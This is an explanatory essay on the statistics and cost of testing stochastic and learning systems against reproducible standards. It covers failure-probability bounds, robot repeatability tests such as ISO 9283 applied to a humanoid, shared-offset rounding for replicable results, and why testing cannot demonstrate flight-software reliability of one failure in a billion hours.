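# Why testing stochastic learning systems against reproducible standards is hard: Monte Carlo performance bounds and their cost

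## How repeated runs give an average or a bound, and what they cost

Monte Carlo simulation means running a system many times under randomly drawn conditions and computing statistics from the results. Engineers use it when they can learn little from a single trial, such as when testing an autopilot that has to cope with sensor faults, a car in traffic, or a chatbot that words its answer differently each time. A *run* is one complete trial, simulated or real, that ends in a score or in a pass or fail. A tester uses the runs to compute a *performance average*, the system's expected score over the conditions it will meet, or a *performance bound*, a limit within which that average (or nearly every individual run) stays. A bound has a *confidence level*, which is the share of repeated test campaigns in which a bound computed this way would be correct.

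Estimating an average or a bound from repeated runs is an old method, and the mathematics is mostly short. The method is harder to use when the result determines whether a product meets a standard. A standard is meant to lead two laboratories testing the same product to the same verdict, but chance can make their results differ. More runs help, but the number needed can be more than anyone can afford.

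### Why one run is enough for ordinary software

Test standards take their vocabulary from measurement, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the terms in *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023). *Accuracy* is how close a test result is to the true value. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same operator repeats the same method on identical items, with the same equipment, in the same place and within a short time. *Reproducibility*, which is harder to achieve, is how closely results agree between different laboratories with different operators and equipment. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, advises that a specification list which conditions changed and which did not.

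This all assumes, as ISO spells out, that "exactly the identical item is being measured, in exactly the same way". Results still scatter a little, which ISO attributes to random errors in the measuring procedure. If the same steel block is weighed twice, for example, the readings differ because of the scale, while the block stays the same. With stochastic learning systems, the item being measured also varies.

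Ordinary software is closer to the steel block. In *Software and systems engineering* (2020), ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, define a deterministic system as one that always produces the same outputs and final state from the same inputs and starting state. If such a system, for example a pocket calculator, is also a *fixed version*, meaning that its software and any learned parameters do not change during or after the test, one run per condition is enough because a second would give the same result. If two laboratories get different results under the same conditions, at least one of them has made a mistake.

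A *stochastic* system acts partly at random. For example, a robot vacuum that turns by a random angle whenever it bumps into a chair leg will take a different path through the same room each time, so it may miss a corner on one run that it cleaned on the run before.

An *adaptive* system changes its behaviour with experience, as a phone keyboard does when it learns its owner's slang. ISO/IEC use the term "self-learning system" for one that changes through trial and error. If a laboratory tests the keyboard in March and again in June, the keyboard will have changed between the two tests.

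A *networked* system affects and reacts to other systems or people that are acting at the same time. For example, when a navigation app sends drivers around a traffic jam, they fill the side street and the app's advice changes. Testing one phone in isolation leaves out most of what makes the advice good or bad.

Randomness in a system's surroundings has the same effect on a test as randomness inside the system. Picchiami, in *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking*, tested a model of the autopilot that steered the Apollo 11 lunar module. The model is deterministic, but the simulated sensors develop faults at random moments, four seconds apart on average, and each fault lasts about a second. The score measures how far the module strays from the attitude the pilot asked for. It varies from run to run because of these faults, so the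 tester still needs statistics.

Laboratories that disagree can easily get identical results by using the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its chance draws. But this reproduces only one run, and another seed might have reversed the verdict.

### Checking every case, or sampling

Exhaustive verification avoids the whole problem by proving that the system behaves correctly in every possible condition, and a proof needs no confidence level. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calls this provable deterministic safety, meaning that no failure occurs in any possible scenario.

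Model checking, the usual automated method, becomes impractical for large systems because it works through the states that a system can reach. In his lecture notes *Statistical Model Checking*, Melatti writes that the time and memory it needs grow at least in proportion to the number of states, which can easily be billions for a real system. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, so twenty variables with ten settings each make 10²⁰ combinations. As far as He and colleagues know, no one has established that a car in real traffic will never crash.

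Sampling supports a weaker claim, that the probability of failure is below some threshold. The tester draws conditions from the *operating distribution*, which is how often each condition occurs in real use, and runs the system on them. He and colleagues argue that bounding the failure probability is the right target for complex machines. Such a bound allows failures in some corner cases as long as they are rare enough in total, so anyone who needs to know that a particular corner case is safe still has to check that case separately.

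### The average and its error

Take a test with two outcomes and write 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Let *p* be the *failure probability*, the chance that one run ends in the failure the test has defined. After *n* runs with results x₁ to xₙ, the Monte Carlo estimate is simply the share of failures:

p̂ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

On average over many campaigns this equals *p*. In any one campaign it is off by some amount, and the typical size of that amount follows in two steps. A single result that is 1 with probability *p* has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, so the sum has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the sum by *n* divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

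standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a system fails one time in ten, measuring its failure rate over 1,000 runs gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.9 points either side of the estimate. A laboratory that repeats all 1,000 runs should expect its two results to differ by no more than 2.6 points 95% of the time, a figure ISO calls the repeatability limit. Two different laboratories cannot expect closer agreement than this.

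Now suppose the standard allows a failure rate of 10% and the system's true rate is exactly 10%. Each laboratory passes it about half the time, so the two disagree about half the time. More runs do not change this, but they narrow the range of true failure rates around 10% for which such disagreement is common. Whoever writes the standard has to decide how narrow to make that range, given the extra runs required.

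For rare failures the absolute error misleads, since an error of 0.001 is tiny beside one in ten and hopeless beside one in a million. The relative error is the useful quantity:

standard error / p = √( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1 / √(np)

The product *np* is the number of failures the tester can expect to see. So the precision depends on the failures collected and hardly at all on the successes. To get a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, 100 failures take 10⁸ runs. At ten seconds a run on one machine, that is a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years. (And 10% is not especially precise: the 95% interval still runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million.)

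With far fewer runs, the formula breaks down and can give a misleading result. Tuffin, in *Rare event simulation*, considers an event with probability 10⁻⁹, which takes a billion runs on average to occur once. A tester who does fewer will usually see no failures, estimate both the probability and the standard error as zero, and report an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly suggests that the probability is known exactly.

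### What a campaign without failures proves

Seeing no failures does carry information, and a different formula extracts it. Suppose the true failure probability is *p*. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a clean campaign to be unlikely if the system is as bad as *p*. For a confidence level *C*, "unlikely" means a chance of no more than 1 − C:

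(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so flips the inequality, gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and at 95% confidence ln(0.05) is about −3, so the rule of thumb is that the tester needs 3/p runs without a failure. To state that failures occur less than once in a million runs, the tester needs about three million runs without one. For robots that handle goods, He and colleagues cite a threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item, which would require a robot to handle 29,956 items in a row without a failure.

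Melatti derives the same formula as a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the failure probability is at least some limit, and a clean campaign rejects it because at most 5% of campaigns would be clean if it were true. The tester cannot conclude that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how common bad systems were to begin with.

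A failure is simpler to interpret if the aim is to find bugs, because one is enough to prove that the system can fail. If the aim is to bound the failure rate, a tester who plans from the start to tolerate one failure needs more runs, about 4.7/p, to make the same claim. Planning this from the start matters because a system right at the limit passes the zero-failure test 5% of the time. A developer who discards each failed campaign and tries again therefore has a better than even chance of passing by the fourteenth attempt.

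The zero-failure test also often rejects good systems. A system that fails ten times less often than the limit allows can expect 0.3 failures over 3/p runs, so it passes about 74% of the time. Two laboratories that both follow the procedure perfectly will then disagree in 38% of cases. Disagreement falls to around 6% only when the system is about a hundred times better than the limit. The test therefore rarely passes bad systems, but it is rather poor at producing the same verdict twice, as a standard should.

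### Scores, and the worst run

Many tests give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, such as the share of a room cleaned. The tester may know nothing about how the scores spread. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case. If μ is the true average and *t* the margin that the tester wants, then for *n* independent runs

probability that the measured average misses μ by *t* or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

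Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40) / (2t²), or about 18,400 runs for a margin of plus or minus 0.01. The usual normal approximation gives at most 9,604, so this bound requires roughly twice as many runs. However, its guarantee holds for any number of runs and any spread of scores, without relying on that approximation.

Because the inequality allows for the worst possible spread, it is impractical for rare failures. A margin of one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs, compared with three million for the zero-failure bound.

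A bound on the average score does not limit how bad the worst run can be. For example, one delivery robot might score 0.999 on every delivery, while another scores 1 on 999 deliveries out of 1,000 and 0 on the remaining one, when it falls down a staircase. Both average 0.999, so a tester who reports only the average cannot distinguish them, however many runs the test includes.

To say something about single runs, the tester can keep the worst score out of *n* runs and use that as the bound. He and colleagues describe this in the language of finance, as an upper bound on the "value at risk". The confidence that at least a share 1 − ε of all future runs will be no worse than the worst one seen is

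1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The reason is the same as for a campaign without failures. The bound is wrong only if none of the *n* runs is among the worst fraction ε of all possible runs, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Covering 99.9% of possible runs with 95% confidence therefore takes 2,995 runs, whatever the system or score.

This bound takes few runs to establish, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 0.1% of runs can be. For the second robot, 2,995 runs would almost certainly include a staircase, and the tester would report a worst score of 0, which is true and at least alarming. If the staircase came up once in 100,000 deliveries, the same test would most likely report a perfect score, and it would still be correct to say that 99.9% of runs are that good.

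### What drives the cost

Here are the figures so far, with the time they take at ten seconds a run on one machine.

| What the tester wants to state | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of one in a million, relative standard error 10% | 100 million | 32 years |
| Failure probability below one in a million, no failures seen, 95% confidence | 3.0 million | 347 days |
| Average score to within 0.01, 95% confidence | 18,445 | 2.1 days |
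| 99.9% of runs no worse than the worst one seen, 95% confidence | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |

The number of variables appears nowhere in the formulas. This is the great attraction of sampling. A tester who checks a grid of conditions multiplies the work with every variable added, while 18,400 random runs pin down an average to within 0.01 whether the conditions have two variables or two thousand. (A simulator with two thousand variables may well be slower per run, but that is a separate bill.)

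The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare failure is. According to Ridder and Tuffin, the sample size required for a fixed relative precision grows like 1/p, where p is the probability of failure, so a system that fails a tenth as often needs about ten times as many runs. For aircraft and driverless cars, He and colleagues write of "impractically large n". Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and reweighting the results.

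The time a run takes varies enormously. Melatti and several co-authors built a tool that estimates how likely a neighbourhood's electricity demand is to exceed what its substation can safely carry when households stray from their expected use. Melatti reports that the estimates easily took on the order of a billion samples. One machine would have needed about a month, so each sample took a few thousandths of a second at most. Spread over 89 workers, the job took less than two hours. That speed-up is larger than 89, so either the month is a loose figure or each worker had several processors. Independent runs split well across machines, so a developer who can pay for more machines can finish sooner.

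The Apollo autopilot is a small model by modern standards, and each run of it took Picchiami about 7.2 seconds. (The paper gives no unit, but its totals only make sense in seconds.) A billion runs would take more than two centuries on one machine. Where a run is a physical trial, such as a mile driven on a public road, doing more runs in parallel requires more cars. Quindlen complained more generally in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2017), that the statistical techniques engineers rely on to verify autonomous and adaptive systems need a large number of simulations or experiments.

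The error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Testers can avoid some unnecessary runs with a stopping rule, an algorithm that ends the campaign once the results so far give a good enough estimate. Picchiami compared two such rules on the autopilot. Both are proven to come within a constant factor of the fewest runs possible, but for the same precision they still differed by as much as 31.3 million runs, or about seven years of computing on a single machine. Which rule needed fewer runs depended on the precision demanded and sometimes on the particular random sequence of faults, so the tester could not tell beforehand which to use.

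The last driver is how often the system changes. Runs of the old version are evidence only about that version, so after an update the count of clean runs goes back to zero unless someone can argue that the update left the relevant behaviour alone. The three-million-run campaign in the table takes 347 days on one machine. A developer who ships an update every month would need about a dozen machines running continuously to complete each campaign by the time the next version arrives.

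There is no natural moment to start testing a system that learns in use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification on testing AI, describes continuous learning systems, which train continually in small steps. It calls for continuous testing of systems that can change behaviour in production, and treats periodically repeating the initial model tests as essential to consistent performance. This is sensible advice, but it makes testing a recurring cost.

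### What the formulas assume

Every number above depends on three assumptions. The arithmetic still produces an answer when one of them fails, so these assumptions deserve more suspicion than they usually get.

The runs have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs a robot 10,000 times, 100 times on each of 100 floor plans. Runs on the same floor plan tend to have similar results, because a layout that makes the robot fail once tends to make it fail again. If the correlation between two runs on the same plan is only 0.1, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give as much information, is about 917. A tester who puts 10,000 into the formula reports an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

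Every run has to test the same fixed version of the system. If the system learns during testing, the early and late runs measure different versions, and the average doesn't describe either one. If it learns afterwards, the figure is right for the version tested but may not be right for the product in use.

The test conditions have to follow the same distribution as the real operating conditions. Suppose a vehicle fails once in 10,000 runs on ice and never otherwise, and 1% of its real journeys are on ice. Its failure probability is one in a million. If the simulator has ice on only 0.1% of journeys, the estimate converges to one in ten million as the number of runs grows. The operating distribution can also change after the test. ISO/IEC use the term "concept drift" for a change over time in the statistical properties of input data that makes a model perform worse, which can happen even if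 nobody has modified the system.

He and colleagues show that the true failure probability is at most the measured share of failures plus three errors: the sampling error, the gap between the simulated system and the real one, and the gap between the simulated environment and the real one. More runs reduce only the sampling error. The number of variables also affects the environment gap, because a distribution over two thousand variables is very hard to get right and about as hard to check. In the ice example, a billion runs would reduce the relative standard error to 10%, but the answer would still be wrong by a factor of ten.

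## A robot-arm standard applied to a humanoid robot

An industrial robot arm is about as repeatable as a moving machine gets. It makes the same movement all day, and its buyer mostly wants to know how closely it will return to the same point. *Manipulating industrial robots* (ISO, 1998), which engineers call ISO 9283, specifies how to measure this. ISO confirmed the 1998 edition in 2021, and laboratories still use it on new designs.

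In ISO 9283, "repeatability" means how tightly a robot's stops cluster around one point. This is a property of the robot, so a test can be repeatable even when the robot's repeatability is poor, provided that every laboratory measures the same spread.

### Thirty stops at each of five points

The tester defines the largest imaginary cube that fits in the part of the robot's reach that its users need most. Five target points lie on a diagonal plane through the cube, one at the centre and four near the corners. The arm moves between the points repeatedly at full speed, carrying its full rated load, while an instrument records where the tool comes to rest. The room stays within two degrees of a stated temperature, normally 20 °C.

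For each target, the tester averages the recorded positions to find the centre of the cluster. The distance from there to the commanded position is the robot's accuracy. The tester then measures how far each stop lies from the centre and computes the mean of those distances, l̄, and their standard deviation, S:

positioning repeatability = l̄ + 3S

ISO 9283 recommends 20 to 50 samples per point, according to Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports 2.63 mm from 30 samples per point, compared with about 0.1 mm for collaborative arms with high gear ratios.

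A robot can have good repeatability but poor accuracy, returning to nearly the same wrong position each time. Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, measured a positioning repeatability of 14.5 micrometres on a KUKA arm. Before proper calibration, the same arm's average position error was about 7.6 mm.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, a sphere of radius l̄ + 3S contains about 99.5% of stops. *A Likelihood-Based Pose Estimation Method for Robotic Arm Repeatability Measurement* describes normal errors as a widely accepted assumption for robot arms. Without that assumption, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at least 90% of stops lie inside the sphere.

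The calculation also assumes that all the stops come from one unchanging distribution. Tobuschat and colleagues warmed up their arm for about five hours, then measured it overnight for fourteen. The tool's resting position still drifted slowly, apparently with the temperature of the room. They subtracted this drift before calculating the 14.5 micrometres, so the figure describes how the arm would behave in a room with a steadier temperature. For a factory arm, the correction is only micrometres, small enough that the arm would stay within the manufacturer's figure of 60 micrometres without it.

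### The same test on a robot that has to balance

Weng and colleagues adapted the procedure to a Universal Robots UR10e arm and a Unitree G1, a humanoid that has to stay upright while it reaches. They used one reference point instead of five. In each run, the G1 moved its hand to a random target on its right, waited at least three seconds, returned to a point near its torso and waited again. The score was the hand's displacement in millimetres.

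Three complete trials of the UR10e gave the same average displacement, 0.017 mm, with negligible variance. Three trials of the G1 gave clearly different averages and spreads, although each had 250 runs, at least five times what ISO 9283 recommends. Weng and colleagues then conducted 200 trials of 700 runs each, and the averages still varied between trials.

They acknowledge that some of this scatter may come from the robot's own limitations. The test still has a problem, because a buyer who sends the same G1 to two laboratories gets two different results. The remedy depends on how the robot varies. If the G1 varies a lot from run to run, more runs will bring the laboratories' averages together. If it changes between trials, for example because its joints warm up, the laboratories are measuring different true values and more runs will not help.

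### Accurate without being repeatable

Weng and colleagues define the two properties of a test separately. Write *g* for the error limit and *c* for the chance of missing it. A test is accurate if

probability that the result lies within g of the true value ≥ 1 − c

and repeatable if, for two independent executions on the same system,

probability that the two results are equal ≥ 1 − β

where β is the tolerated chance of disagreement. The second condition demands exact equality. Suppose the true score is 0.42 and the error limit is 0.05. One laboratory measures 0.401 and another 0.446. Both tests are accurate, and the figures differ. Averages with enough decimal places will practically never coincide.

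Repeatability alone does not make a test useful. As Weng and colleagues point out, a test that always reports the middle of the scale, whatever the robot does, is perfectly repeatable.

Small differences matter when they change a ranking. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) pushed a simulated two-legged robot to see how often it fell under each of two controllers. They tested each controller 35 times with a conventional stopping rule and compared every result for one with every result for the other. In 35 of the 1,225 comparisons, the controller that generally fell more often appeared safer.

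### Rounding to cells

The remedy is to round, in a way that everyone agrees on beforehand:

1. The first laboratory chooses *g*, *c* and β, and divides the scale into cells of equal width *a*.
2. Each laboratory runs the system until its average is within *g* of the true value with confidence 1 − c.
3. It finds the cell that contains its average and reports the midpoint of that cell.

Rounding changes a result by at most half a cell, or *a*/2, so if the average is within *g* of the true value, the reported figure is within *g* + *a*/2 of it.

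For the G1, Weng and colleagues set *g* to 0.1 mm, *c* to 5% and β to 10%. Their formula gives cells about 0.19 mm wide and a total error of at most 0.195 mm. They ran the test once to establish a reference and repeated it 200 times, with 598 to 601 runs in each repetition. The reported figure matched the reference in 196 of the 200 repetitions. About 96% of pairs of repetitions agree with each other, which is above the guaranteed 90%.

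This is a good result, but the comparison with the ISO-style procedure is uneven because the 700-run averages were unrounded and so had almost no chance of agreeing exactly. Rounding them to the same cells would make the comparison fairer.

The laboratories stopped after about 600 runs because of the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance seen during the test. If V is that variance and *m* the range of possible scores, the tester can stop once

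g ≥ √( 2V · ln(2/c) / n ) + 7m · ln(2/c) / ( 3(n − 1) )

Hoeffding's inequality would have required about 6,600 runs. (Weng and colleagues' count of 600 fits the usual form of the rule, given above, although they print it with *m* squared, which would require at least 3,100 runs here.) Even if every run had given the same score, the second term alone would have required 518 runs, because it covers the possibility that large errors exist but have not shown up yet.

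That protection depends on *m*, which Weng and colleagues set at 6 mm. They acknowledge that the displacement has no theoretical limit, but every displacement they observed was below 6 mm. A G1 that fell over once in ten thousand reaches would violate this bound.

They also tested how well the G1 follows commands to walk at a given speed, scoring it from 0 (perfect) to 1. In simulation, they chose the commands in four ways and did ten trials with each. All 40 trials gave a score of about 0.47, although some needed 442 runs and others up to 650. On the physical robot, two trials a week apart took 240 and 222 runs, and both gave 0.39.

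The gap between 0.47 and 0.39 is just larger than a cell, which is 0.076 wide, and this suggests that the simulator does not match the robot. The agreement between the two physical trials is weaker evidence, since two results can easily land in the same cell. The stopping rule also assumed that no weighted score would exceed 0.7, although the scale goes up to 1. Weng and colleagues say that stricter settings would have required an impractical number of physical tests.

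### A true value on the boundary

Rounding can make two laboratories report different results when the system's true failure rate is on the boundary between two cells. Suppose the cells are 0.1 wide and the true rate is 0.30, which is also a boundary. If one laboratory measures 0.299 and the other 0.301, the first reports 0.25 and the second 0.35. Both measurements are within 0.001 of the true rate, but the reports differ by a whole cell. More runs do not help, just as they do not help with a system that is exactly on a pass mark.

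Moving the boundaries only moves the problem to another system. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed rule can avoid it. If a test uses *n* runs and each system in a row has a failure probability 1/(10*n*) higher than the last, neighbouring systems produce such similar results that their chances of receiving any particular report differ by at most 10 percentage points.

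Suppose a test reports one particular figure for each system at least two-thirds of the time. The first system's figure must also come up at least 57% of the time for the second system, whose own figure comes up at least 67% of the time. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so the two figures must be the same. The same argument applies to each successive pair of systems. At least two-thirds of the time, the test therefore reports the same figure for a system that fails 10% of the time as for one that fails 90% of the time, so it cannot be accurate.

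Dixon and colleagues note that a fixed grid still limits the possible reports to two if each average is within half a cell of the true value. Two laboratories could therefore count results in neighbouring cells as agreement. This works for a published score, but not for a verdict if the pass mark lies between the two cells.

In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) get around the impossibility by letting the laboratories share a random number. This number, drawn between 0 and *a*, sets the position of the first boundary, and the other boundaries follow at intervals of *a*. All the laboratories use the same boundaries, but each makes its own runs, unlike laboratories that share a random seed.

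If both averages are within *g* of the true value, they are at most 2g apart. A randomly placed boundary falls between two points a distance *d* apart with probability d/a, as long as *d* is no larger than a cell. So

probability that a boundary separates the two results ≤ 2g/a

Capito and colleagues suggest that a regulator could draw the offset and share it with the testers as a "secret" code. Secrecy would also keep a developer from tuning a product to fall just on the right side of a boundary. But the guarantee is an average over possible offsets. Once the regulator has drawn one, laboratories will still disagree about a product whose true value lies on a boundary. Drawing a new offset for each product would make sense, so that no product stays on a boundary through every retest.

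### Why any fixed partition is not enough

The system at 0.30 is a counterexample to Weng and colleagues' further claim that their guarantee holds for any set of equal cells, as long as everyone uses the same set. If the claim were true, a standard could print the boundaries, but their derivation calculates the chance of sharing a cell only for a random offset.

The derivation has another problem, even with a random offset. It starts from a lower bound on how often two accurate results lie close together. For results that are both within *g* of the true value, it states that

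probability that they differ by at most d ≥ (4gd − d²) / (4g²)

The right-hand side is the exact probability that two results are at most *d* apart when errors are spread evenly between −*g* and +*g*. Other arrangements can produce fewer close pairs, although Weng and colleagues argue that none can. Suppose half the results are too high by *g* and half are too low by *g*. Half of all pairs are then 2*g* apart. By the formula, nearly all pairs should be at most *d* apart when *d* is just below 2*g*, but only half are.

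The next step is to average the chance of sharing a cell over these distances. For evenly spread errors, the correct integral is (6ga − a²) / (12g²). Weng and colleagues give (4ga − a²) / (4g²), which is the probability that the two results lie within one cell width of each other. Results that close can still fall in different cells.

With the settings for the G1's hand, the published expression gives 99.7% and the corrected one gives 65%. After allowing for averages that miss the error limit, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 59%, even assuming evenly spread errors. In the worst case, two averages can be 0.2 mm apart, which is wider than a cell, so the bound 2g/a provides no guarantee.

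The likely reason that 196 of 200 repetitions agreed is that the averages were far more precise than the error limit required. Under the stopping rule, 600 runs imply a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm between runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the average was about 0.005 mm, a twentieth of *g*. A randomly placed rounding boundary would fall between two such averages only about 3% of the time. The experiment supports rounding as a practical method, but it does not resolve the problem with the theorem.

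Drift in the robot's performance limits both versions. Weng and colleagues present their method as suitable for robots whose performance changes, because the inequality does not require every run to follow the same distribution. A laboratory can therefore bound the average performance during its own test. But if the robot performs differently during the other laboratory's test, the two laboratories are estimating different averages, even with shared cells.

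### The price of the same answer

A valid guarantee needs cells much wider than the error of each average. But wide cells make the reported figure coarse, so the averages have to become very precise to compensate. Let *T* be the total error that the standard allows and *r* the tolerated risk that a boundary separates the results. Then

T = g + a/2 and r = 2g/a

Solving these for *g* gives

g = T · r / (1 + r)

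The number of runs grows with 1/g², so repeatability multiplies the original cost by ((1 + r)/r)². For a score between 0 and 1, a total error of 0.05 and 95% confidence in each average, Hoeffding's inequality gives these figures:

| Boundary risk | Error limit for each average | Cell width | Runs per laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeatability required | 0.05 | no cells | 740 |
| 20% | 0.0083 | 0.083 | 27,000 |
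| 10% | 0.0045 | 0.091 | 89,000 |
| 5% | 0.0024 | 0.095 | 325,000 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.099 | 7.5 million |

At a boundary risk of 10%, each laboratory needs 121 times as many runs as it would for accuracy alone. The total risk of disagreement could be as high as 20%, because each of the two laboratories' averages also has a 5% chance of missing its error limit. Holding the total to 10% takes about 175,000 runs per laboratory, using the formula from Impagliazzo and colleagues.

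These are worst-case guarantees, and real tests often do better. Capito and colleagues used 145,800 runs per test on a simulated pendulum, with a total error of 0.1 and a guarantee of only 60% agreement. They repeated the test 100 times for each of three controllers, and each controller's reports were all identical.

A better rounding method cannot remove most of the extra sampling that reproducibility requires. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove this for the simple task of deciding whether a coin lands heads more or less than half the time, given that the rate differs from half by at least *t*. If the tolerated disagreement is β, the number of tosses must grow at least in proportion to 1/(t²β²), whereas accuracy alone needs only about 1/t².

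The verdict has to change somewhere between the two margins, and laboratories will disagree about coins near that point. A shared random number can shift this range of coins unpredictably, but only more tosses can narrow it. Halving the risk of disagreement takes four times as many tosses.

The G1's hand would need fewer runs because its scores vary so little compared with the 6 mm range. Keeping the total error at 0.195 mm and the boundary risk at 10% would take roughly 4,000 runs by the empirical Bernstein rule. This figure again leaves out the chance that an average misses its limit. The two three-second waits in each run would alone add up to almost seven hours, compared with one hour for the 600 runs that Weng and colleagues used.

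## Flight software and one failure in a billion hours

The G1 moves its hand a little differently each time, so a tester needs statistics. Flight-control software is deterministic and does not change between updates, so one run per condition is enough. Yet researchers at NASA and City University in London argued in the early 1990s that no practical amount of testing could show that such software is as safe as aviation requires.

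### Why fixed code fails at random times

Software does not wear out, and as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs, like those of the Apollo autopilot, depend partly on chance. Suppose a flight computer divides by the difference between two airspeed readings and stops working whenever they are exactly equal. The bug has the same effect every time, but nobody can predict when a gust will make the readings equal.

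Engineers call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from random hardware breakdowns. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the word very misleading. The fault is systematic, but the time of the next failure is still random, so a tester needs probabilities for software too.

Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on one input, and let *K* be the number of inputs per hour. Over *t* hours,

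failure probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

A flight-control program typically handles at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the failure probability of the whole flight below 10⁻⁹, the failure probability per input, *p*, has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Targets this strict come from accident records. According to AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems together are allowed one such accident in ten million hours. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, a number it describes as arbitrary, and splits the allowance equally among them. This gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per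 hour, or one failure in a billion hours.

### A million years of testing

The traditional way to measure reliability is a life test, in which the tester runs several copies under real operating conditions and waits for failures. If μ is the average time to failure of one copy, *n* the number of copies and *r* the number of failures to wait for, and the tester replaces each copy that fails, then

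expected length of the test = μ · r / n

Butler and Finelli apply this to a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, whose average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure takes this long:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

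They add that the cost of fault-tolerant computers rarely allows more than ten copies. A single failure also gives very little information about the rate. With the zero-failure bound, reaching 95% confidence takes three times as long as the table shows. The example is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, but even at 10⁻⁹, one copy would need 114,000 years of testing.

All this assumes that *p* stays constant. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if *p* varies during the mission, the tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time, after putting the system into a random state it could have reached by then. They conclude that if the constant case is intractable, nobody should expect the varying case to be tractable. The varying case would include a system that learns in flight.

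### Bug counts and faster tests

A *reliability growth model* estimates a program's failure rate from the history of bugs found and fixed before any final test. The developer runs the program until it fails, fixes the bug, runs it again and records how the failure rate falls. The model fits a curve to these rates and extrapolates to the final version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, A1, the failure probability per input fell from 98% at the first bug to 0.08% at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each bug appears about a quarter as often as the one before. The developer would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted a rate below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per input. For the other five programs, finding the last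 bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

For A1, the growth model therefore shortens the million-year test by a factor of just over three. Even this reduction depends on extrapolating from a curve through six points over another eleven orders of magnitude.

Real bugs can be just as rare. Littlewood reproduces Adams's figures for nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of operation. The latest repair may also have added a new fault, which no trend in the earlier data can rule out. For safety-critical software, Littlewood cautiously advises restarting the count of failure-free operating time after every fix.

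Running the tests faster than real time looks more promising. If each test takes *R* hours and the mission may fail with probability *P*, the expected time to the first failure is

R · K · t / P

Testing time depends heavily on *K*, the number of inputs per hour. At a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and 32 years for one that receives an input every hour. At ten inputs a second, the time is back to 1.14 million years. A tester cannot choose *K*, because an aircraft has to correct its course many times a second. Systems that receive fewer inputs also tend to do more work on each one, so each test takes longer.

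Combining the two ideas does not make the method practical either. If a system receives one input a minute and is tested a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug that the growth model requires would take 42 years for A1 and between 19 and 66 years across the six programs.

### Three programs and a vote

Aircraft designers protect against hardware failure by installing spare components, and the same trick might work for software. Three teams write separate programs from one specification, the aircraft runs all three, and a voter takes the majority answer. The system then fails only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each fails with probability *p* and they fail independently,

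failure probability per input = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If *p* is one in a million, the vote fails on about three in 10¹² inputs. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A tester can measure a failure rate of one in a million, so if failures were independent, three feasible tests could replace the impossible one.

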